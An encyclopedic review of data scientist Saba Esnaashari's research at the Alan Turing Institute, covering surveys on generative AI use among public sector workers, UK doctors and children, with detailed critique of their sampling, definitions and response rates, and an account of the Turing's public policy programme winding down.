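# Saba Esnaashari: research on AI in public services at the Alan Turing Institute

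## Education, role and collaborators

Saba Esnaashari is a data scientist who has worked on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in public services at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI. Much of this research consists of surveys in which Esnaashari and colleagues asked public sector workers, doctors and children which AI tools they use, what they get out of them and what worries them. In other papers, Esnaashari and co-authors estimated how much government work AI could take over, or tested language models on tasks that civil servants usually do by hand.

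The surveys of public sector workers cover three types of AI, which *Generative AI is already widespread in the Public Sector* (Bright, Enock and colleagues, 2024) describes with examples. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text or images in response to a request. Decision-support AI predicts, recommends or ranks options to help a person decide, such as a hospital tool that triages emergency patients by their symptoms. Perceptive AI processes images or sound, such as facial recognition that checks a passport photo. Distinguishing these types lets the researchers compare two routes by which AI enters the workplace. Anyone with an internet connection can start using generative AI at work without their employer buying or introducing it (bottom-up adoption), whereas decision-support and perceptive systems have usually come through central procurement.

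The definitions changed in a later survey covering the UK, the USA, South Africa and the EU. In *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) defined perceptive AI as systems that optimise the workings of a healthcare service, for instance by predicting missed appointments. This describes forecasting rather than the processing of images or sound, and it does not fit facial recognition, their example elsewhere in the paper. The wording appears to be left over from a health questionnaire. If respondents saw it, the paper's figures for perceptive AI are hard to interpret. Its figures for generative AI are easier to interpret because that definition names ChatGPT.

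### Education and role

The known details of Esnaashari's education come from Terrapinn's *Saba Esnaashari*, an undated, first-person speaker biography for the Connected Britain conference. Esnaashari lists a bachelor's and a master's degree in computer science, followed by a master's in economics at University College London (UCL), which they completed before joining the Turing. They do not name the university where they studied computer science.

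In their biography, Esnaashari describes themselves as a data scientist in the AI for Public Services team, supporting research to bring AI and machine learning into public decision-making. They mention four projects with outside bodies: a tool for analysing consultation responses with the Department for Transport, a study of children and generative AI with the LEGO Group, a survey of doctors with the General Medical Council (the regulator of UK doctors), and work with the London Borough of Camden on allocating scarce social resources and identifying families in trouble early. Esnaashari writes about the survey of doctors in the past tense and the LEGO study in the present tense. The doctors responded in the winter of 2023–24 and the report on children came out in 2025, so Esnaashari probably wrote the biography between those dates.

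All of this comes from Esnaashari's own descriptions. The papers' bylines confirm the affiliation with the Turing's public policy programme, but a search found no Turing staff page to confirm the degrees or job title.

### The public policy programme and what became of it

The Turing is an independent charity with its registered office at the British Library in London. Its public policy programme dates from 2018, when the Oxford Internet Institute announced that Helen Margetts, a former director of the institute, would run the programme (*OII’s Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme*, 2018). Cosmina Dorobantu became co-director. Her slides about the programme, *Rethink government with AI* (2022), list four aims, chosen after meetings with hundreds of policymakers: to help policymakers draw on data science and AI in their decisions, to work out how they can do so ethically, to make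 public services better, and to help shape the rules for these technologies.

The Alan Turing Institute's page on the programme's impact lists guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions, written with the UK's data protection regulator; a human rights risk assessment adopted by the Council of Europe; and surveys on deepfakes and online misinformation. Esnaashari's team handled the programme's work on public services and, according to AI Watch's page *Jonathan Bright*, specialised in how machine learning and AI can improve government services.

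The programme lost its leadership in 2025. Margetts directed it until June, according to Pearson's interview with her, *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*. By early September Dorobantu had also left, and the government was asked in a parliamentary question about the programme's "potential closure". The minister Lord Vallance neither confirmed nor denied it. He replied that the Turing had begun a consultation, following a review in 2024, to concentrate on fewer projects, and that as an independent organisation it was handling the matter internally (Parallel Parliament, *Alan Turing Institute*, 2025).

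The whole institute was in difficulty by then. Times Higher Education covered its turn towards defence in *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure*. Holyrood reports in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* that a whistleblowing complaint to the Charity Commission in August accused the leadership of misusing public funds and creating a toxic working environment, and that the chief executive, Jean Innes, stepped down afterwards. The institute relaunched in October without public policy among its three areas, which Horton (2025) lists in *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* as defence and national security, environment and sustainability, and health.

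It is less clear whether the programme formally closed, as no announcement turned up. Its web page was still online in May 2026, but the newest item dated from February 2025 and the site's menu no longer showed public policy among the main research areas. Some work on public services continues at the Turing under other headings. For example, *Government deepens private sector tech push with AI partnerships* (Horton, 2026) describes a fellowship, funded by Meta and run through the institute, that places AI experts inside government for a year. The November 2026 survey still lists the Public Policy Programme as an affiliation for four of its five authors. This is weak evidence that the programme survives, because the team collected the data in March 2025, before Margetts left, and researchers often list the place where they did the work. The programme most likely wound down without an announcement.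 The institute has steadied somewhat, and Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reports that a midterm review found "positive progress".

### Collaborators

Jonathan Bright led the AI for Public Services team and has co-written more with Esnaashari than almost anyone, including all seven papers named below. Bright was an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute before joining the Turing, according to MIT Technology Review's *Jonathan Bright*, and in 2024 also headed the Turing's work on online safety. Bright was later Head of Public Services and AI Safety, according to the episode notes of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics. Bright's only affiliation on the November 2026 paper is pattrn.ai, a UK organisation.

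Youmna Hashem co-wrote the same seven papers and is second author of the study of doctors. Hashem was still affiliated with the Turing in November 2026.

Florence Enock worked with Esnaashari on the 2023 survey of UK public sector workers, as its second author, and has since moved to the Oxford Internet Institute. There she and Margetts, who was also part of the old programme, have continued related research by surveying the general public about chatbots in *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026).

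Esnaashari's affiliations on the November 2026 paper are the Turing's Public Policy Programme and UCL's Institute for Global Prosperity. The byline gives no job title at either and no start date for the UCL affiliation.

### Publications

The earliest paper found, from March 2023, contains no data. In *A multidomain relational framework to guide institutional AI research and adoption*, Straub, Morgan and colleagues (2023) argued that researchers who study AI in public bodies use the same terms to mean different things. A computer scientist may use "fairness" for a mathematical property of a model's outputs, and an ethicist for something much broader, and few people connect the two meanings. They proposed sorting concepts into three domains: operational (how a system and the people around it perform), epistemic (what people can know about it, such as whether its decisions can be explained)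 and normative (whether it is right to use it, and for whom).

Esnaashari's first paper as lead author uses that scheme. *Approaches to the Algorithmic Allocation of Public Resources* (Esnaashari, Bright and colleagues, 2023) reviews algorithms that share out scarce public resources. The team searched the literature from 2020 to 2023, found 1,070 papers and kept the 75 in which an algorithm directly allocated something to individuals. They analysed each on measures grouped under the same three domains, plus a fourth, thematic one for the paper's policy area.

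Esnaashari and colleagues distinguished two approaches to allocating resources such as hospital beds. A designer can take the number of beds as given and look for the allocation that minimises waiting, or can set an acceptable wait and look for the fewest beds that will achieve it. They called the first approach human-oriented, and 76% of the papers they reviewed took it. They found reports of large gains, with waiting times or success rates sometimes improving by as much as half, but only about a third of the papers gave any ethical reasoning for the algorithm's goal, and very few dealt with bias. Healthcare accounted for 71% of the papers, so the review is a much better guide to hospital scheduling than to housing or welfare, where it covered only a handful of cases.

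Esnaashari's other papers are more applied. *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) estimates how many government transactions AI could help automate. *MIMDE* (Francis, Esnaashari and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on extracting points from free-text survey answers. *Exploring doctors' perspectives on generative-AI and diagnostic-decision-support systems* (Esnaashari, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) reports the survey of doctors and was published in the peer-reviewed journal *BMJ Health & Care Informatics*.

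| Date | Work | Esnaashari's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Framework for research on institutional AI (Straub and colleagues) | Fifth of six |
| October 2023 | Review of allocation algorithms (Esnaashari and colleagues) | First of six |
| January 2024 | Survey of UK public sector workers, carried out in November 2023 (Bright and colleagues) | Third of six |
| March 2024 | Estimate of automatable government transactions (Straub and colleagues) | Seventh of eight |
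| November 2024 | Test of language models on survey responses (Francis and colleagues) | Second of six |
| July 2025 | Survey of UK doctors (Esnaashari and colleagues) | First of six |
| 2025 | Survey report on children and generative AI | Second |
| 2025 | Report on how public sector workers spend their time | Last of seven |
| November 2026 | Survey of public sector workers in four regions (Esnaashari and colleagues) | First of five |

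Esnaashari is listed first on three papers of this kind. By convention, that place usually goes to the person who did most of the work, but it doesn't show who designed a questionnaire, ran the analysis or wrote the recommendations.

### Individual and joint views

Esnaashari wrote all of these works with others, so the public positions in them are joint, and most concern guidance, training and workload. In the 2023 survey, Esnaashari and their co-authors argued that the UK public sector should find more systematic ways of using generative AI, because workers were taking it up without clear rules. In the paper on doctors, Esnaashari and colleagues pointed out how few doctors felt they had enough training.

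The November 2026 paper has the most specific recommendations. Esnaashari and colleagues recommend that governments and employers share their guidance through supervisors, induction and the tools themselves, rather than only publishing it. They want targeted training for frontline staff and for professions such as social welfare and housing. They also ask employers to track workload and wellbeing alongside efficiency, in case the time AI saves leads to higher demands on staff. They return to the question, raised in the 2023 survey, of whether governments should depend on a few large technology companies or invest in their own models, but do not settle it.

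Very little is on record from Esnaashari alone. In the Terrapinn biography they are hopeful about the consultation tool they were helping to build, writing that it could lighten the load on civil servants and even "increase the precision and chance of capturing everyone's voice". They also spoke at AI UK 2024, the Turing's conference, in a session on Camden Council scheduled for the research stage (Alan Turing Institute, 2024). Leeds Institute for Data Analytics' *Our AI UK 2024 Top Picks* lists the other speakers as Tariq Khan and Beata Karolina Lisowska from Camden, Lasana Harris of UCL and the writer Timandra Harkness.

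A short search for talks, interviews and posts found nothing by Esnaashari on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) or on extreme risks from AI. The surveys record more immediate worries about privacy, bias, accuracy, job security and missing guidance.

### Terms used in the surveys

Both surveys of public sector workers recruited through Prolific, an online pool of people who have signed up to take paid surveys. These people may be more comfortable with technology than public sector workers in general. The Oxford survey by Enock and Margetts, which also used Prolific, suggests how much this could matter. Its sample was matched to the UK population on age, gender and region, yet 92.7% of respondents had used a chatbot at least once, compared with 58% of the public in a 2026 study that Enock and Margetts cite by the polling firm Ipsos. Differences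 in wording and method may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it.

Esnaashari and colleagues did not weight the four-region survey, and they say that the sample does not represent each country's public sector. Analysts often use weighting when a sample's makeup differs from the population's. If a survey has too many young respondents, the analyst counts each of their answers for less and each older person's for more, until the sample matches the population. This works only for traits that the analyst knows about and can measure. For example, the 60-year-olds in a sample might like computers more than most people their age, and weighting by age would not correct for that.

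Self-report is what respondents say about their own use, productivity or knowledge, rather than a direct measurement. For example, a worker may report that ChatGPT has made them more productive without anyone having timed the work. Answers about knowledge can be even less reliable. In the four-region survey, 9% of American respondents claimed to know of the British government's framework for generative AI, slightly more than the 8% of British respondents who did.

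## Surveys of public sector workers recruited online

Esnaashari and their co-authors surveyed public sector workers through the online panel Prolific in November 2023 and March 2025. In the first survey, 22% of UK respondents used generative AI at work, and in the second, 55% had used it. Use has certainly grown, but the two figures probably overstate the rise because the researchers changed the question. The second survey's American figures look much too high compared with those from a random-sample survey, but its British figures for education are more credible.

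### The UK in November 2023

A year after ChatGPT became available, Bright and colleagues surveyed 938 people who worked in the National Health Service (NHS), schools, universities, social care or the emergency services. Of these, 22% used generative AI in their work, compared with 10% for decision-support AI and 9% for perceptive AI. Almost 60% of the generative AI users used it at least weekly. Of all respondents, 45% knew that people in their area of work used generative AI.

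Generative AI use was highest in universities (36.4%) and schools (30.5%), and much lower in the NHS (17%), the emergency services (12%) and social care (11%). Men were about 50% more likely than women to use it, and people under 30 were about three times as likely as people over 60. The researchers knew where people worked but not what job they did. Someone in a school might teach or run its computers, and one of the ChatGPT users the researchers quote was an IT technician.

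Only 16% of respondents worried that AI would eventually replace them, although this rose to 25% in universities, where use was also highest.

Only 32% said that their workplace had clear guidance on generative AI. Bright and colleagues present this in their summary as a share of all respondents, but according to their appendix they asked only the 209 people who used generative AI, so the 32% is about 67 people. The figure also leaves out anyone who followed a clear instruction from their employer not to use ChatGPT.

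NHS workers surveyed for the paper estimated that, on average, they spent almost 50% of their working time on bureaucracy and that AI could bring this below 30%, saving about one day in five. The researchers first asked people what share of their week went on administration, then asked those who thought AI could reduce it how much of that time it could save. A 40% saving would reduce a 50% share to 30%.

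This average reflects only what respondents believed. Just 17% of the NHS workers used generative AI in their jobs, so most were guessing about a tool they did not use at work. The average also depends on whether the researchers counted people who said AI would not help as zero or left them out, which would give a bigger saving. Bright and colleagues nevertheless suggested that a saved day could make a "powerful case" for a four-day week.

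Civil servants later reported much more modest time savings. In the *Civil Service People Survey 2025*, which 343,961 people answered, the UK government asked its staff how much time AI tools had saved them. In the median organisation, 27% said an hour or more a week. The share was 57% in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and 22% in the tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs. These are still people's own estimates, and civil servants do different work from nurses.

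### Four regions in March 2025

For the second survey, Esnaashari and colleagues recruited 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries. They pooled the seven EU countries, which had between 59 and 91 participants each.

| Region | Respondents | Have used generative AI at work | Say their organisation has adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 999 | 55% | 36% |
| USA | 950 | 70% | 32% |
| EU (seven countries) | 568 | 65% | 19% |
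| South Africa | 845 | 84% | Just over 50% |

In every region, more respondents had used generative AI than said their employer had adopted any AI. The gap was widest in education in the EU, where 86% of respondents had used some type of AI but only 22% said their employer had adopted any.

The researchers take this gap as evidence of bottom-up adoption. Bright and colleagues thought this might explain why users were so positive, since workers can fit the tool to their own job. But those workers also have to judge the risks alone. Esnaashari and colleagues add that people whose employers provide no tool are probably using consumer products on consumer terms, so privacy concerns are most pressing for them.

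Other research supports this account. The polling company Public First surveyed 345 UK public sector workers in late 2025 and concluded in *Public Sector AI Adoption* that adoption was "driven from the bottom up" and that people learned about AI mainly from colleagues. The UK survey was part of a ten-country study, published as the *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026). Across that study, among enthusiastic AI users in workplaces that offer few AI tools, 64% used personal logins and 70% used AI for work without their manager knowing. Google sponsored the study, and Public First's *Methodology* describes recruitment through paid online panels, so the study shares the main weakness of the Prolific surveys.

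Workers may not know whether their employers have adopted AI, however. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) covers a survey of English councils that ended in February 2025, a month before the Prolific survey. Peters (2025) reports in *AI use increases but barriers remain* that only 11% of councils were using no AI. Yet only 36% of the UK respondents on Prolific, nearly half of whom worked in local government, said that their organisation had adopted AI. Both figures could be right if many councils use AI in a few teams and the rest of the staff never hear of it. The figures for organisational adoption would then partly measure how much workers know about their employers' use of AI.

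The gap may also have narrowed since. By late 2025, 89% of the American public servants who used AI at work told Public First that they had access to AI tools through their organisation. This figure includes publicly available tools, so some employers may have allowed ChatGPT rather than bought anything.

People used generative AI mostly for office work. More than 70% of users wrote emails with it, and more than half used it to edit documents or write reports. In every profession, people used it least for working directly with the public. Use was lowest in social welfare and housing, at 49%, but users there often relied on it for meeting minutes. ChatGPT was still the most popular tool, followed by Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. In 2023, Gemini, then called Bard, was second with only 5% of users.

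### Productivity and rising expectations

About 80% of people who had used generative AI said it made them more productive, and 67% said it freed up time for more creative or enjoyable work. Supervisors were more positive than other staff (85% against 75%). Esnaashari and colleagues also asked former users why they had stopped using AI, but they do not report the answers, which would have helped balance these positive results.

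About 30% of users said that generative AI had increased what their employer expected of them. In their summary, the researchers write that "only" 29% reported higher expectations, and wonder whether the technology has transformed work yet. But in their discussion, they treat nearly the same figure as a warning that higher demands may absorb the time saved, and so ask employers to track workload and wellbeing as well as output.

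The warning applies mainly to South Africa. More than half of the generative AI users there said their employers expected more of them, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the UK, the EU and the USA. South Africans made up under a third of all the users but, on these figures, more than half of those who reported higher expectations. More than 70% of South African users also said that generative AI had changed the scope of their daily work, compared with around 40% elsewhere.

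The time that AI saves can go to other work even if no manager raises a target. In June 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,033 UK teachers about AI, and Kenney reports the results in *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*. Of the teachers who used AI, 51% said that it eased their workload, but only 35% worked fewer hours as a result and 55% worked the same hours as before. Most felt that other demands had taken up the time. This is better evidence for the researchers' concern than their own question about expectations, because YouGov asked about hours. The results suggest that their advice to track workload applies in British schools too, where a question about what employers expect might have missed the problem.

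### Concerns and guidance

More than 70% of all respondents to the 2025 survey were concerned about the security and privacy of AI systems, and more than half thought that bias could be a serious problem in their field. Concern about bias was highest in social welfare and housing, at nearly 70%. Among users, 45% worried about accuracy. Only 16% of users and 23% of non-users worried about job security.

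More than half of respondents said there was not enough guidance. Esnaashari and colleagues argue that guidance exists but does not reach workers, and point out that only 8% of UK respondents knew of the Generative AI Framework for HM Government more than a year after its publication. They therefore advise passing guidance on through supervisors. This seems sensible, because supervisors use generative AI more than other staff (77% against 62%) and know more of the guidelines.

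The 8% is hard to interpret. Besides the Americans mentioned earlier, nearly 30% of South African respondents claimed to know of the framework. Including an invented guideline in the list would have shown how many people ticked names that only sounded familiar. But only 21% of UK respondents worked in central government, and a teacher who has never heard of a framework for HM Government may still have good guidance from their school.

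Many workers lack an AI policy from their own employer, and publicising the national framework better would not give them one. In the YouGov poll, 48% of teachers said their school had no written AI policy, and another 19% did not know whether it had one. Of the UK workers in the Public First study, 46% said that leaders gave no clear guidance, and around two in five were unsure what they could use AI for.

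Some independent evidence supports working through managers. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector*, Makridis's analysis for the polling company Gallup, covers US public bodies that had adopted AI. Where managers strongly supported AI, 65% of employees used it frequently, compared with 37% where support was low. However, managers may be more supportive where their teams are already keen, and these figures don't measure how carefully employees used AI.

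Esnaashari and colleagues also recommend targeted training for frontline staff, who know less about the guidelines than other workers do. In their discussion they rely on frontline staff being more likely to use generative AI (71% against 64%), which contradicts their statement in the results that the difference was not significant.

With more than 3,000 respondents, a seven-point gap would normally be too large to put down to chance. The likely explanation is that the researchers tested it with a regression, which compares people who are alike in other respects, such as age and country. South Africans used generative AI most and were also the most likely to work on the front line, so part of the raw gap may be a difference between countries. The case for training holds either way, because it depends only on frontline staff using these tools about as much as everyone else.

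### Sampling error, panel bias and the rise since 2023

The usual margin of error for a survey percentage covers only chance differences in who is sampled. For a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the 22% in the 2023 survey, this is 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78/938), or about 0.027. If the researchers had repeatedly picked 938 public sector workers at random, about 95% of the samples would have given a percentage within 2.7 points of the true figure.

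The survey's respondents were not a random sample of public sector workers. If workers who use generative AI were twice as likely to join Prolific as workers who don't, a true usage rate of about 12% would appear in the survey as 22%. A sample ten times as large would still give 22%, but with a margin of error of less than one point.

Gallup's surveys suggest that this matters in the USA. Gallup questions a random sample of workers from a probability-based panel, as KSL explains, so it chooses whom to invite instead of waiting for volunteers. Makridis reports that 43% of US public sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in the last quarter of 2025, and 21% used it several times a week or more. Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* reports that 40% of all US employees used AI at least a few times a year in the second quarter, shortly after the Prolific survey. In the Prolific sample,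 74% of American public sector workers had used some type of AI at work.

Part of the difference comes from people who have stopped using AI at work. Across the whole Prolific sample, 74% had used it but only 63% still did. If the American respondents followed the same pattern, about 63% of them were current users, still 20 points above Gallup's later figure for the public sector. Differences in wording may explain some of that gap, but panel bias probably explains a large part of it.

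Another problem with the comparisons between regions is that Esnaashari and colleagues did not weight the results, although 52% of the South African respondents were under 30, compared with 12% of the British ones. Age would account for only about 6 points of the 29-point gap in generative AI use between the two samples, if each age group used it at the survey's overall rate for that group.

Language may matter more in the EU. The researchers ran the survey only in English and expected "minor comprehension differences", but Polish or Spanish workers who take paid surveys in English are unlikely to be typical of their country's public sector.

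The printed definition of decision-support AI covers only medical decisions, a problem similar to the misplaced healthcare definition of perceptive AI described earlier. Neither definition would make much sense to a teacher, yet 67% of South African respondents said they had used perceptive AI.

Differences in the mix of professions surveyed explain little of the reported rise in UK use of AI from 22% in 2023 to 55% in 2025. Education, health, social care and the emergency services made up the whole of the 2023 sample and about three quarters of the UK sample in 2025. Recalculating the 2023 result with the 2025 balance between those four groups still gives about 22%. The professions added in 2025 used AI slightly less than those four, so they did not push the total up.

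The change of question is more serious. Bright and colleagues asked whether people "make use of" generative AI, and only asked those who had said they knew of such systems in their area of work. The 2025 figures appear to include everyone who has ever used it at work, because the four regional figures, averaged over all respondents, come to 68%, the same share that Esnaashari and colleagues say "have used" generative AI. If British users had given it up at the same rate as AI users in the whole sample, about 47% would have been current users in 2025, still more than double the 2023 figure.

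The difference between trying AI and using it regularly can be much larger than this. New Zealand's Public Service Commission found in the 2025 census of public servants that 33% had used AI for work, but only 14% used it regularly.

The Department for Education's *GenAI in education Educator and expert views report* found that 42% of primary and secondary teachers in England had used generative AI in their role by November 2023. That is higher than the 30.5% of school staff who were using it in the Prolific survey that month, probably because the department's figure includes teachers who had only tried it. The department later surveyed teachers drawn at random from staff records. *School and college voice* (2025) put the share who had used generative AI at 50% in November 2024, and the survey's December 2025 round put it at around 80%. In the March 2025 Prolific survey, 70% of UK education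 workers had used some type of AI, which is between those two figures.

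## Surveys of doctors and of children, parents and teachers

### Doctors on the UK medical register

For their survey of doctors, Esnaashari and colleagues contacted a random sample of about 30,000 doctors on the UK medical register, and 929 completed the survey between December 2023 and January 2024. The register gave them a list of everyone they wanted to study, which they did not have for public sector workers.

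The survey covered generative AI and two types specific to healthcare. Diagnostic decision support identifies a condition or predicts a patient's risk. Some hospitals use it to analyse brain scans and triage stroke patients. "System efficiency" AI helps run a health service, for instance by forecasting staff levels. The misplaced definition of perceptive AI in the four-region survey probably comes from the definition of "system efficiency" AI in this one.

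The researchers weighted the answers by age, gender, registration status and whether the doctor had qualified in the UK, the EU or elsewhere. After this weighting, 29% of doctors had used some form of AI in their practice in the previous 12 months. Generative AI and decision support were each used by 16% of doctors, and system efficiency and other types together by 7%. Use of any AI ranged from 11% in psychiatry to 48% in radiology.

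Men and younger doctors were more likely to use generative AI, but neither group was more likely to use decision support. Esnaashari and colleagues suggest that women may prefer established systems. Another possible explanation is that hospitals introduce decision support for whole departments, so a doctor's own interest in new technology matters less.

Just over half of the doctors (52%) were optimistic about bringing AI into healthcare, and 24% were pessimistic. Optimism was more common among AI users than non-users (63% against 47%) and among men than women (61% against 43%). Only 15% of the doctors worried about their job security.

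The researchers then asked AI users about the system they used most.

| Share who agreed | Generative AI users (113) | Decision-support users (126) |
|---|---|---|
| It has increased my productivity | 62% | 45% |
| It improves my clinical decision-making | 19% | 62% |
| I have had sufficient training on it | 15% | 56% |
| I know how to raise concerns about it | 20% | 44% |
| I could explain its outputs to patients | 34% | 70% |

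Some of these differences reflect what the tools are for. A doctor who uses ChatGPT to reword letters has no reason to say that it improves clinical decisions. Esnaashari and colleagues counted "not applicable" answers as neutral, and 54% of generative AI users were in this combined group when asked about clinical decisions, while 26% disagreed that the tools improved them. The figures on explaining outputs need the same care, since only 16% of generative AI users said they could not explain them.

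Among generative AI users, 45% disagreed that they had had enough training, compared with 17% of decision-support users. This is probably because a hospital that buys software for reading scans can train its staff and tell them where to report faults, while a doctor who starts using ChatGPT on their own gets no such training or guidance. Esnaashari and colleagues also found that doctors who had received training were more likely to know how to raise concerns. This is only a correlation, and hospitals that train their staff well may also have better reporting procedures. Formally introducing a tool also doesn't ensure that doctors know how to raise concerns, since fewer than half of the decision-support users did.

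### The 3% response rate

Only about 3% of the doctors contacted completed the survey. The 270 who used AI make up less than 1% of those contacted, so the 29% figure is reliable only if the doctors who did not respond were much like those who did. Esnaashari and colleagues acknowledge that doctors interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. Weighting cannot correct for this. If AI users were twice as likely as non-users to respond, the true figure would be about 17%.

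The 16% of doctors who used generative AI is close to the figures from other surveys around that time, which is somewhat reassuring. In the 2023 Prolific survey, 17% of NHS workers used it, and another team found in February 2024 that 20% of general practitioners (GPs) did. But all three samples were people who chose to answer, so all three figures could be too high.

Only 12% of the doctors surveyed agreed that they had received enough training to understand their professional responsibilities when using AI, and 70% disagreed. Because of the same bias, the share in the whole profession may be even lower, since doctors who are keen on AI have probably sought out more training than their colleagues.

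The small size of the groups also makes the figures less certain. For 113 people, a figure of 62% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way, even if the sample is random. The 17-point gap in productivity between the two groups has a margin of about 13 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from 5 to 30 points. The other gaps in the table are all at least 24 points, which is too large to be explained by chance.

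### Follow-up interviews with 17 doctors

The General Medical Council (GMC), which had supported the survey, later commissioned interviews with 17 of the respondents who had used AI. The interviews took place between August and October 2024. According to the GMC's *Understanding doctors’ experiences of using artificial intelligence (AI) in the UK*, these doctors were confident that they understood their professional responsibilities.

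That can be consistent with the 12% in the survey, which covers all doctors, most of whom had not used AI. The interviewees were users who had agreed to talk about it, and all but one still used it. The two findings also concern different things. A doctor can feel sure of their responsibilities without any training by applying a rule they already know, that whoever treats the patient is responsible for the decision. The interviewees reasoned this way, and they still wanted more training.

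In the General Medical Council's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine*, doctors who use generative AI describe precautions they worked out for themselves, such as asking it for templates and leaving out patients' personal details.

This doesn't remove the conflict entirely, because even among AI users in the survey, only 37% said they understood who is responsible when a decision involving AI goes wrong, and 42% said they did not. Seventeen volunteers are not enough to overturn that result, and they could feel confident about the rules without knowing them.

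The interviews are more useful for explaining the survey. They support the account that doctors generally found generative AI themselves, whereas employers often introduced decision support. Some interviewees did not know whether software they used counted as AI. Doctors like them may have wrongly answered "no" in the survey, which would make the 29% too low and partly offset the bias from interested doctors.

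### General practitioners since 2024

GPs' use of generative AI has grown a great deal since the survey. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) reports that 52% of 1,004 GPs used it in clinical practice in January 2026, up from 25% a year earlier and 20% in early 2024. The researchers recruit GPs through Doctors.net.uk and give them a £7.50 voucher. These volunteers may be keener on technology than other GPs, but the recruitment method is the same each year, so the rise is more reliable than any single year's figure. GPs are fewer than a fifth of registered doctors, and hospital doctors' use may differ.

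Among users, 70% said generative AI had reduced their work burden, almost the same as the 71% a year earlier. The benefits therefore do not seem limited to early enthusiasts.

GPs used it most for writing letters (51% of users) and taking notes during consultations (41%), but 28% used it for differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms. That share of users hasn't changed since 2024, but there are now far more users, so the share of all GPs surveyed who use it this way has risen from about 6% to 14%. This makes the division in Esnaashari and colleagues' table between a tool for paperwork and a tool for clinical decisions less useful. They had written that generative AI might blur the line between their categories.

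Training was still rare a year after their survey. In January 2025, 95% of GPs had received no training on generative AI from their employer (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025, *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*). Only 11% said their employer had encouraged them to use it, and 3% said their employer had forbidden it.

Employers have since begun to supply more of the tools. The Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 2,108 GPs, of whom 28% used AI. Of all the GPs, 13% used only tools from their practice, 11% used only tools they had obtained themselves and 4% used both. It was still common for users to obtain their own tools, but most had at least one from their practice.

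AI scribes are medical software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. In *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of current users had chosen their scribe on a colleague's recommendation, while 26% used one their practice had commissioned.

Estimates of how many GPs use scribes vary widely. Derksen and colleagues found that 40% of 598 GPs used them. *Ambient AI in primary care* reports a figure of 14% among 1,003 GPs surveyed in August 2025, and in Blease and colleagues' January 2026 survey about 21% of GPs used generative AI to take notes during consultations. Timing and wording may explain some of the difference, but weighting does not, because it raised Derksen and colleagues' figure to 43%. How each team found its respondents probably matters more. The survey of doctors had a response rate of 3%, so its results could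 be skewed in the same way.

Mistakes by AI scribes go into patients' records. In the August 2025 survey, 32% of scribe users said errors occurred often or always, and 14% reported errors with significant or critical implications. Because of these errors, it is more serious now if only one in five generative AI users knows how to raise a concern, as in Esnaashari and colleagues' survey.

### Children aged 8 to 12

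*Understanding the Impacts of Generative AI Use on Children* (Hashem, Esnaashari and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys. The LEGO Group funded the study. In November 2024 YouGov questioned 780 children aged 8 to 12, each with a parent or carer, from its UK online panel, and weighted the results to match the age and gender of UK children in that age range. The researchers surveyed 1,001 schoolteachers through Prolific.

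In the survey of children, 22% said they had used generative AI, ranging from 15% of 8-year-olds to 27% of 12-year-olds. UKTN's *Experts call for AI policy to have a greater focus* (2025) described these children as using it "regularly", which overstates the result, because about a quarter of them had used it only once or a few times. Roughly 16% of all the children used it at least monthly, and about one in ten at least weekly. More children have probably started using it in the two years since the survey.

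Some children may have used generative AI without knowing what it was called, since 55% had never heard the term. The doctors were similarly unsure which of their software was AI.

Children who used generative AI mostly used it to make fun pictures (43%), find something out (43%), entertain themselves (40%) or get help with homework (37%). ChatGPT was the most popular tool (58%), and 27% used Snapchat's My AI. When the researchers asked all the children how they would find out about the world's longest rivers for homework, more than three quarters mentioned the internet, a search engine or a digital device, but fewer than 10% mentioned an AI tool.

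Children at private schools were much more likely to have used generative AI than those at state schools (52% against 18%). The survey included only 76 private school pupils, so their figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, but the gap is far larger. Home may explain the gap more than school does. Someone used generative AI in 89% of private school pupils' households, compared with 51% of state school pupils' households, and use was also higher in London and among better-off families. The researchers do not separate these influences, so their figures can't show that private schools cause children to use AI.

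Comparisons among the pupils who had used generative AI are much weaker, because only 40 of them were at private schools. Hashem and colleagues report that 64% of private school users "always" trusted what their tool produced, compared with 20% of state school users.

The same problem affects the findings on children with additional learning needs, who were more likely than other users to use AI for personal advice (39% against 16%) and for company (37% against 22%). Hashem and colleagues call both differences significant. They do not give the number of users with additional needs, but it must be about 35, since these children used AI at a similar rate to the rest. With a group that small, the difference for personal advice is probably real, but the one for company could be due to chance. Even a few children confiding in a chatbot is a good reason to study this with a larger sample.

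### Asking children through their parents

YouGov reached the children through their parents. The parents answered first, including questions about their own and their child's use of AI, and then handed the survey over. Some children may have answered with a parent beside them or asked for help. They may have hidden things their parents would disapprove of, such as copying homework or asking a chatbot about something personal, or repeated what they had just heard their parent say.

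Hashem and colleagues found that parents' and children's reports of use matched closely. This could mean that the parents knew what their children were doing, or that the children gave answers their parents could see. Surveying children privately at school would help distinguish the two.

The overlap between parents' and children's attitudes is open to the same doubt. Of the child users who were most excited about generative AI, 93% had parents who felt positive about their using it. That is only 17 points above the 76% of all parents of child users who felt positive, and some of the difference could come from parents and children filling in the survey together.

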